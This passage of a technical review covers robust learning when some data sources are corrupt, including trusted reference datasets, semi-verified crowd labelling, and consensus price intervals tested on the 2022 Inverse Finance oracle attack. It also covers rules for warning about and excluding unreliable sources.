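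This is the same problem as voting on one item when half of the voters may be corrupt. Nine of the ten companies are honest, but only two have information about invoices, and one of those is corrupt. To train a single classifier, the learner therefore needs more than 2β sources that cover each kind of input, however many sources there are in total.

The problem disappears if the learner can give each firm its own filter. Firm 1 gets one that treats invoices as spam, and Firm 2 gets one that treats them as genuine. The honest firm then has a correct filter, and the lying firm's filter doesn't matter.

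Training a separate filter from scratch for every source would waste the knowledge they share, so Qiao's algorithm reuses rules where it can:

1. It looks for a group of at least 90% of the remaining sources whose examples all fit a single rule.
2. It tests that rule on fresh examples from each remaining source.
3. Each source for which the rule is accurate keeps it and leaves the process, which removes at least half of the remaining sources in each round.
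4. Once corrupt sources could make up more than a tenth of those remaining, it trains a separate rule for each.

This requires on the order of β + ln K times as many examples in total as learning from one honest source, provided K is at most proportional to the VC dimension. With 1,000 sources and β = 10, β + ln K is about 17, whereas training every filter separately multiplies the number of examples by 1,000.

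The dependence on β is unavoidable. In Qiao's worst case, only one honest source has informative examples, and each corrupt source imitates it using a different made-up rule. The learner cannot tell which of these β + 1 sources is honest, so it has to learn a rule for each.

The algorithm is too slow when there are many sources. With 100, it may have to check about 19 trillion possible groups. Qiao conjectures that when the number of corrupt sources grows with K, no fast algorithm can work with much less data than separate training needs. He assumes that honest labels are never wrong, which makes it easy to test whether a rule suits a source.

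Testing is much harder when honest labels contain errors. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) study K sources that have different inputs but share a best rule. They assume no adversary, which could only make the task harder. Without label errors, learning a rule for each source takes on the order of (d + K)/ε examples. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, it takes at least on the order of d/ε + K × min(1/ε², d/ε). For 100 sources, d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the requirement rises from about 110,000 examples to about 1.1 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. More examples are needed because the learner must check whether a rule disagrees with 25% of a source's labels, as the best rule does, or with 26%. Data from the other sources can't replace this check.

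### Honest sources that need slightly different rules

Hospitals with different patients may need similar but not identical rules. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026) give the strongest recent bounds for this situation in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*. Each honest source has its own best values for a model's d parameters (d is no longer the VC dimension here), and these values lie within a distance h of a common centre. The learner tries to estimate the best values for every honest source while an adversary controls up to β of the K sources.

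When the task is to estimate averages of normally distributed data, no method can guarantee an error much smaller than

√(d/(Km)) + min(h, √(d/m)) + (β/K)/√m.

The three terms are the error due to limited data, to differences between the honest sources, and to corruption. The middle term never exceeds √(d/m), roughly the error of a source that learns alone.

Tian and colleagues prove that the error term due to corruption is √d times larger than this lower limit for several popular methods, where d is the number of parameters. These include methods that pull the sources' estimates toward a shared centre and methods that score each source separately as a possible outlier. For 100 sources, ten of them corrupt, with 10,000 examples each and 100 parameters, the corruption term is about 0.01 for these methods and 0.001 in the lower limit.

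The extra error arises because corrupt sources are hard to detect one at a time when the estimates have many dimensions. Chance alone puts an honest source's estimate about √(d/m) from the truth, in a random direction. The corrupt sources can all place their estimates at that same distance in one shared direction. No single estimate looks unusual, but together they shift the average away from the truth. They also increase the variance of the estimates in that direction, to about ten times its normal value in this example.

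Tian and colleagues' own method uses this clue. It trains the models by gradient descent and filters the sources' gradients at each step, using an estimate of how much honest gradients should vary. Its error matches the lower limits, apart from logarithmic factors, in a broad range of cases. The proof requires the loss to be smooth and strongly curved near the best parameters, a condition that large neural networks generally don't meet. The proof also bounds the error in the parameters, so it doesn't close the gap between Konstantinov and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for general classifiers.

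Work on neural networks relies more on experiments. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), participants train image classifiers without a central server, and each one collects updates from a random sample of the others. With up to 20% of participants corrupt, the method was about as accurate as robust methods in which every participant communicates with all the others, and it needed far less communication.

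### Adding a small trusted dataset

All these guarantees for a single classifier require most sources to be honest, but a small dataset that the learner has checked itself can remove this requirement.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare every source with such a reference dataset. The learner computes the discrepancy d_i between source i and the reference data, then chooses weights w_i that add up to 1 and minimise

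Σ w_i d_i + λ√(Σ w_i²/m_i),

where m_i is the number of examples from source i. The first part favours sources that resemble the reference data. The second favours spreading the weight over many examples, and λ sets the balance between them. The learner then trains on all the sources with these weights.

Suppose that four sources supply 100 examples each and λ = 1. Three have a discrepancy of 0.05, and the fourth, which is corrupt, has 0.45. Weighting all four sources equally gives a total of 0.20, and using only one good source gives 0.15. Splitting the weight equally among the three good sources gives about 0.11, so the learner, which minimizes the total, selects this weighting over the other two.

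Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on photographs of animals, where the task was to recognise attributes such as "black". The learner had 500 trusted images and 59 other sources of 500 images each. The researchers corrupted some sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images, and repeated this for 85 attributes. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupt, the method was clearly more accurate than training on the trusted images alone in 442 of the 510 combinations of attribute and corruption type, and clearly worse in none. With all 59 corrupt, it was about as accurate as training on the trusted images alone.

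The gains were smaller on Amazon reviews, where the learner had 100 trusted reviews of one product and 100 reviews of each of 956 others. The method misclassified 28.9% of reviews, compared with 30.1% when training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% when training on all the reviews without weighting. Methods based on medians misclassified at least 32.5%. Nobody had corrupted these reviews, so the experiment shows that the method can also handle honest sources that are less relevant.

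These experiments did not test corruptions designed to defeat the weighting. The theory assumes an adversary that can change the distribution a source samples from but cannot choose individual examples after seeing the data. A small reference dataset also limits the protection. If a rule is wrong 30% of the time, its measured error on 100 trusted examples typically varies by 4 or 5 percentage points by chance, so an adversary can hide changes of that size.

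If the sources hold private data, each can use a copy of the reference dataset to calculate its own discrepancy. A corrupt source could then report a false value, so Konstantinov and Lampert suggest using trusted hardware for the calculation where necessary. The learner should also consider who receives the reference dataset, because an adversary with a copy knows exactly what its data should resemble.

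### Learning when most workers are corrupt

A learner that chooses which items its workers label can make even better use of trusted answers. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) considers a large pool of crowd workers, most of whom may be adversarial. The learner sends each item to several workers and occasionally asks an expert who is always right. A majority can also be wrong without any malice. Zeng and Shen mention a survey question that asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and more than 60% of people confidently gave the wrong answer.

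Suppose 80% of the workers are adversarial and each honest worker is wrong at most 1% of the time. A wrong label can then get at most 80% + 0.2 × 1%, or 80.2%, of the votes. If more than 80.2% of the workers agree on a label, it must be right, so the learner can use it without asking the expert.

If the workers are more divided, the learner uses the item as a test. It asks the expert for the right label and removes every worker who gave the wrong one. At least 19.8% of the workers are on each side, so the test removes at least that many, but no more than 1% of the honest ones. The honest share of the pool rises from 20% to at least 24.7%. If the learner could poll the whole pool and recalculate the cutoff after each test, the honest share would reach at least 32% after two tests, 47% after three and 87% after four.

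The adversary's workers therefore expose themselves if they lie together, because doing so creates items with divided labels. If they avoid creating such items, the majority label is correct.

A real learner can poll only a sample of the workers for each item, which makes the full algorithm more complicated. Zeng and Shen prove that it still needs only a constant number of expert answers, however large the training set. The number of labels it requests from the crowd is a constant multiple of what it would need if every worker were perfect. Both constants depend on the honest share. The proof requires honest workers' error rate to be below one-sixteenth of that share, or 1.25% when 20% of the workers are honest, which is a strict limit for ordinary annotators.

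The adversary in this model can change labels but cannot choose the items. If the workers supplied their own emails, as the ten companies do, adversarial workers could avoid every email that an honest worker had labelled, and the learner would have no disagreements to test. A practitioner who expects a corrupt majority should therefore choose the items centrally and send each one to many workers.

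## Testing the system and recognising failure

A learner that never observes the consensus label cannot count how often its sets miss it. Park and colleagues instead count how often their sets miss the median of the sources' quotes, which they call the *pseudo-miscoverage rate*. The median is a reasonable substitute when honest quotes stay close together, but it is least reliable during an attack, when the practitioner most needs the test.

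### How the median can mislead

The median comes from the same quotes the learner uses, so both can be wrong at the same time. With one source, the median is that source's quote. If an adversary changes the quote from 9.37 to 0.17, the test treats 0.17 as the right answer and counts an interval from 0.10 to 0.65 as correct.

With three sources, the median fails when two of them are wrong in the same direction. Suppose ether is worth 1068 dollars, but two of the three markets have stopped updating and still quote 1040 and 1041. The median is 1041, so the test rewards a set around 1040 and penalises one around 1068.

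Leaving one source out makes the test less circular. The practitioner forms the consensus set from the other sources, checks whether it contains the omitted source's quote, and repeats this for each source. A miss reveals a disagreement that the median hides, but it doesn't show whether the omitted source or the others were wrong.

The practitioner should also score each set against quotes that arrived after the learner computed it, because the learner has already adjusted to earlier quotes.

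### A year of ether prices

Park and colleagues tested ACon² on the dollar price of ether at one-minute intervals throughout 2021, using quotes from Uniswap, Coinbase and Binance. The total miscoverage target was 1%.

For about the first 200,000 minutes, the miss rates stayed close to their targets. The price then changed abruptly in mid-May, and the rates rose slightly before gradually recovering. Park and colleagues conclude that the consensus sets approximately met the 1% target, measured against the median.

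Their miss rate is an average since the start of the data, so short failures are hard to see. After 200,000 minutes at a 1% miss rate, a full hour of misses raises the average only to 1.03%. A practitioner should also plot the miss rate over the last hour or day and record the longest run of consecutive misses.

Sets with a low miss rate can also be useless. Park and colleagues compared ACon² with intervals that extend one standard deviation of the forecast on each side. These intervals almost never missed, but they were too long to be informative. The forecasting model's minimum noise setting was about 100 dollars, so each interval was at least about 200 dollars long, while ACon²'s consensus sets averaged about 40 dollars.

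### The attack on the INV token

The second dataset contains a real attack on Inverse Finance, a lending service that accepted its own token, INV, as security for loans. On 2 April 2022, an attacker raised the price of INV and borrowed about $15.6 million against it. In the company's own account, *INV Price Manipulation Incident*, Patb (2022) blames an error in how the service's price oracle, Keep3r, sampled prices. Keep3r supplied a time-weighted average of the price on one exchange, SushiSwap.

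According to Rekt's *Inverse Finance*, the attacker swapped 500 ether for about 1,700 INV, which changed the thinly traded SushiSwap price about 50-fold. The attacker then sent many transactions to be first into the next block, while the price was still inflated. Some accounts put the loss at $14.5 million, which, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Attack on Inverse Finance results in a $15.6 million loss*, was the value of the roughly 4,300 ether the attacker got for the borrowed tokens.

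Park and colleagues ran ACon² on quotes from SushiSwap, Uniswap and Coinbase for 1 and 2 April, with β = 1. They used the widened intervals described earlier, so the results do not show how the method would have performed without widening. Prices are in INV per ether, so a lower number means INV is worth more. ACon² computed each set after updating on the quotes in the same row.

| Time | SushiSwap | Uniswap | Coinbase | Three-source consensus set |
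|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:03:50 | 9.37 | 9.18 | 9.14 | 8.91 to 9.64 |
| 11:04:00 | 0.17 | 9.18 | 9.00 | 8.91 to 9.45 |
| 11:04:10 | 4.60 | 5.30 | 9.00 | Empty |
| 11:04:20 | 4.60 | 5.30 | 9.00 | 5.03 to 5.11 |
| 11:04:30 | 4.60 | 5.30 | 9.00 | 5.03 to 5.11 |

By 11:04:00, the attacker had pushed the SushiSwap quote down to 0.17. Uniswap and Coinbase still supported prices between 8.91 and 9.45, so the consensus set hardly changed.

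Ten seconds later, the SushiSwap price had partly recovered and the Uniswap price had fallen to 5.30, which Park and colleagues attribute to arbitrage. No price was in two of the three intervals, so the set was empty. CertiK's *Inverse Finance 02 April 2022* (2022) puts the exploit at 11:04:09. If that time is accurate, a lending service using ACon² would have had either the correct set or an empty one when the attacker asked for the loans, and could have refused them in either case.

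At 11:04:20, the learner returned a narrow interval from 5.03 to 5.11, although Coinbase still quoted 9.00. The interval contained none of the three quotes. It was only the overlap between SushiSwap's interval, 4.08 to 5.11, and Uniswap's, 5.03 to 5.58.

This overlap existed only because the learner had widened SushiSwap's interval from 0.55 INV before the attack to 1.03 INV by 11:04:20, presumably because the threshold update was responding to recent misses. At its original length, the interval would have run from 4.32 to 4.87 and would not have reached Uniswap's. Widening an interval normally reduces misses, but here it helped replace a useful warning with a false consensus.

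The false consensus could have lost a lending service money. At Coinbase's price, the attacker's 1,700 INV were worth about 189 ether. A cautious service would use the top of the consensus set, 5.11 INV per ether, and value them at 333 ether. If it lent two-thirds of that value, it would pay out 222 ether, more than the deposit was worth. The error would still be far smaller than with the manipulated SushiSwap price, which valued the same tokens at about 10,200 ether.

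The guarantee did not apply at 11:04:20. If Uniswap counts as manipulated, β = 1 was too low. If it counts as honest, the assumption of a shared label distribution failed, because two honest markets differed by 3.7 INV.

CryptoSlate (2022) reproduces notes by a community ambassador for Chainlink, a company that supplies price oracles. The ambassador wrote that there was no arbitrage between centralised exchanges, such as Coinbase, and decentralised ones, such as SushiSwap and Uniswap, and that the wider market moved less. This suggests that Coinbase's quote was the best guide to the undisturbed price. The learner could not have known this, because a quote that stays at exactly 9.00 for 30 seconds could instead be out of date.

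### How simpler methods responded

Park and colleagues also ran ACon² with SushiSwap alone and with both SushiSwap and Uniswap. They recorded the median of all three quotes and the Keep3r average as well.

| Time | One source | Two sources | Median | Keep3r average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:03:50 | 9.10 to 9.65 | 8.91 to 9.65 | 9.18 | 8.85 |
| 11:04:00 | 0.10 to 0.65 | 0.10 to 9.45 | 9.00 | 8.86 |
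| 11:04:10 | 4.23 to 4.78 | 4.23 to 5.68 | 5.30 | 0.17 |
| 11:04:20 | 4.32 to 4.87 | 4.32 to 5.58 | 5.30 | 0.17 |
| 11:04:30 | 4.32 to 4.87 | 4.08 to 5.58 | 5.30 | 0.33 |

With one source, the learner followed the false price. With two, the set became so long at 11:04:00 that a user would have known something was wrong. This warning was also brief, because ten seconds later the set was only 1.45 INV long and excluded Coinbase's price.

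The median resisted the attack at 11:04:00, when only one quote was false. It then fell to 5.30 with no indication of an error. The three-source consensus set was better than the median mainly because it was empty at 11:04:10. By 11:04:20, the two gave similar wrong prices.

The Keep3r average was almost unchanged at 11:04:00 but equalled the manipulated price ten seconds later. An average can equal its most extreme value only if it includes no other values, so the averaging window must have been very short. The average was slow to recover, and was still 0.17 after the SushiSwap price had returned to 4.60.

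A longer window would have given much more protection. If SushiSwap quotes 9.37 for 30 minutes except for ten seconds at 0.17, the 30-minute average falls only to 9.32. But a long average responds slowly to genuine changes. Park and colleagues also cite research showing that attackers can manipulate long averages more cheaply by colluding with miners, who choose which transactions enter a block.

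### Tests with planted corruption

A practitioner can learn more from an attack that they have designed, because they know what the data looked like before it. One way to test the system is as follows:

1. Choose a period with no known attack, and save a reference label for each moment. This should come from a trusted outside source if possible, or otherwise from the original quotes.
2. Alter the data from up to β sources and run the learner on the altered data.
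3. Score the learner's sets against the saved labels, without recalculating them from the altered quotes.

The planted attacks should include more than a single large jump. An adversary could also shift a price gradually, make several sources agree on the same false value, withhold reports, or change which sources it corrupts at every step. The practitioner can also corrupt β + 1 sources. The guarantee no longer applies in that case, but the test is useful because it shows whether the system fails with an empty set or with a narrow, plausible interval.

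When planting an attack in past data, the practitioner should also move some honest quotes part of the way toward the false price over the next few steps, as arbitrage did in the INV failure. Replaying the data without this adjustment would not reproduce that failure, because recorded honest quotes do not change in response to a planted attack.

Park and colleagues ran a simulation that includes this kind of response. They set up three markets on a local copy of Ethereum, along with a trader who made random swaps, an arbitrageur, and an adversary who made one very large trade. The attack did not affect the consensus set, although the miss rate rose slightly. They repeated the experiment five times with targets of 1% and 0.1%, and ACon² met both. However, the adversary attacked only one market and did not adapt to the learner, and Park and colleagues again used the median as the right answer.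 The results therefore provide little evidence about how ACon² would perform against a more capable attacker.

When an expert can check the labels, the practitioner can also use hidden test items, but a small number of them is weak evidence that the learner meets a strict target. With 100 items and a target miss rate of 1%, a learner whose true miss rate is 3% would still have at most one miss about 19% of the time.

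### The cost of running on Ethereum

Park and colleagues measured costs over 500 transactions on their local copy of Ethereum. Producing one consensus set took about 0.83 million units of gas with one market, 1.56 million with two and 2.28 million with three. At February 2022 fees, that cost $35.24, $66.02 and $96.80 respectively. The gas figures are more useful for planning because network fees change.

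Most of this cost falls on traders, who pay about $30.80 for a trade that triggers an update instead of the usual $4.78. The service that uses the consensus set pays only about $4.50. Traders would have a strong reason to move to markets that don't use this method, which might leave so little trading that prices became easier to manipulate. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a more efficient implementation.

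### Symptoms and likely causes

The same symptom can have an innocent or a malicious cause. A practitioner can narrow down the possibilities by looking at each source separately.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Empty consensus set | Slow arbitrage, more than β manipulated sources, or thresholds that are still adjusting | Whether the system has just started, and which quotes have moved |
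| Set suddenly much longer | A volatile market, or one source far from the others when few votes are required | Whether every source's interval has grown or only one has moved |
| Set suddenly much shorter | Intervals that barely overlap | How many current quotes are inside the set |
| One source always dissents | An offset, an outage, manipulation, or a source that is right when the others are wrong | Its answers on trusted items |
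| Two sources move together | A real change, a shared data feed, copying, arbitrage or collusion | Whether the other sources follow, and which source moved first |
| A quote stops changing | No trades, or a broken connection | The time of the latest trade |

Counting the quotes inside the consensus set would have caught the false consensus in the INV data. The set contained all three quotes at 11:03:50, two at 11:04:00 and none at 11:04:20. Another clue was that the set had shrunk from 0.73 INV to 0.08. A user who looked only for long sets would have mistaken the shorter length for greater certainty.

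If two sources move together while the others stay where they were, they need investigation, because both may count toward β. Moving together is not suspicious when the whole market moves.

### When to warn about a source and when to exclude it

Excluding a source too quickly can do more harm than keeping it. From 11:04:10, Coinbase's price differed from those on both other exchanges, so a rule that removed the outlier would have discarded the only undisturbed price.

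*ALIVE* (Zhang, Wang and Tian, 2026) proposes different standards of evidence for warning about a source and for excluding it. The learner trains a classifier on labels from at least three sources. After a warning, it takes fewer labels from the suspect source, but it can later reverse this change. Exclusion removes the source's labels from the rest of training.

To gather evidence, the learner picks items in random order and asks every source to label each one. It then measures how often each source disagrees with the label that more than half of the sources gave. With K sources, the rules are:

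- **Warning:** after at least eight items, the source's disagreement rate is above 1/K and above the average rate of the other sources.
- **Exclusion:** the lower confidence limit on the source's rate is above 1/K and above the average of the other sources' upper limits. This must hold on two successive updates with new evidence, and the remaining sources must be able to supply enough training data.

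After n items, the confidence limits are

√(ln(2Kn(n + 1)/δ) / (2n))

above and below the measured rate. With four sources and δ = 5%, this margin is about 15 percentage points after 384 items and 3.4 points after 10,000. The limits hold for all sources and all values of n at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner can therefore check them as often as it likes, and the chance that it ever excludes a source whose true disagreement rate does not meet the standard is at most 5%.

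Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled images. Three sources were always right, and a fourth had a fixed share of its labels changed. The 60% condition had five sources, two of which had changed labels. Each condition had 40 runs. The last column compares the full system with the same training method without auditing, averaged over four training budgets.

| Labels changed | Runs with a warning | Runs with an exclusion | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
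|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 40% | 40 | 40 | −0.24 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 | +0.62 |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | +0.55 |

Every exclusion removed the right source or sources. The learner could not exclude the source with 20% of its labels changed, because that rate is below the 1/K threshold of 25%.

In another test, all four sources were equally unreliable, each wrong on exactly a quarter of the items. A rule that excluded sources as soon as they triggered a warning removed at least one source in every one of the 40 runs, while the stricter rule removed none. All the runs used the same arrangement of errors, so they illustrate the difference between the rules but do not independently confirm the 5% limit.

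Auditing used up part of the training budget, so it was worthwhile only when the bad sources were very bad. Exclusion raised accuracy by an average of 0.19 percentage points compared with warnings alone. The full system was on average 0.20 percentage points more accurate than training without auditing, but this gain did not pass the statistical test Zhang and colleagues set in advance.

Collecting enough evidence was harder with real annotators. In a dataset where 39 people each answered the same 108 yes-or-no questions, 16 people met the standard for exclusion. Zhang and colleagues replayed the questions in 10,000 random orders, and the rule never excluded any of the 16. Excluding people at the first warning caught all 16 but also removed at least one other person every time. A method with tighter confidence limits excluded all 16 and no one else, but typically needed 95 of the 108 questions.

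The majority was right on 75.9% of these questions, compared with 88.9% for Dawid–Skene estimation. Zhang and colleagues prove that a source's disagreement rate can differ from its true error rate by as much as the majority's error rate, which is 24 percentage points here. A source that disagreed with the majority 30% of the time might be wrong anywhere from 6% to 54% of the time. A practitioner should check a suspect source against trusted answers before excluding it permanently.

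The exclusion rule also assumes that each source's labels are fixed and that the same sources take part throughout, and its exclusions are permanent. A β-Byzantine adversary can break the first assumption by behaving honestly during the audit and lying later, or by moving to another source after the learner excludes one. Against such an adversary, suspending a source and checking it again is safer than excluding it permanently.

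The vote threshold should stay the same whichever response the practitioner chooses, and also when a source goes offline. If it were lowered, the adversary's own votes might be enough to insert a false label.
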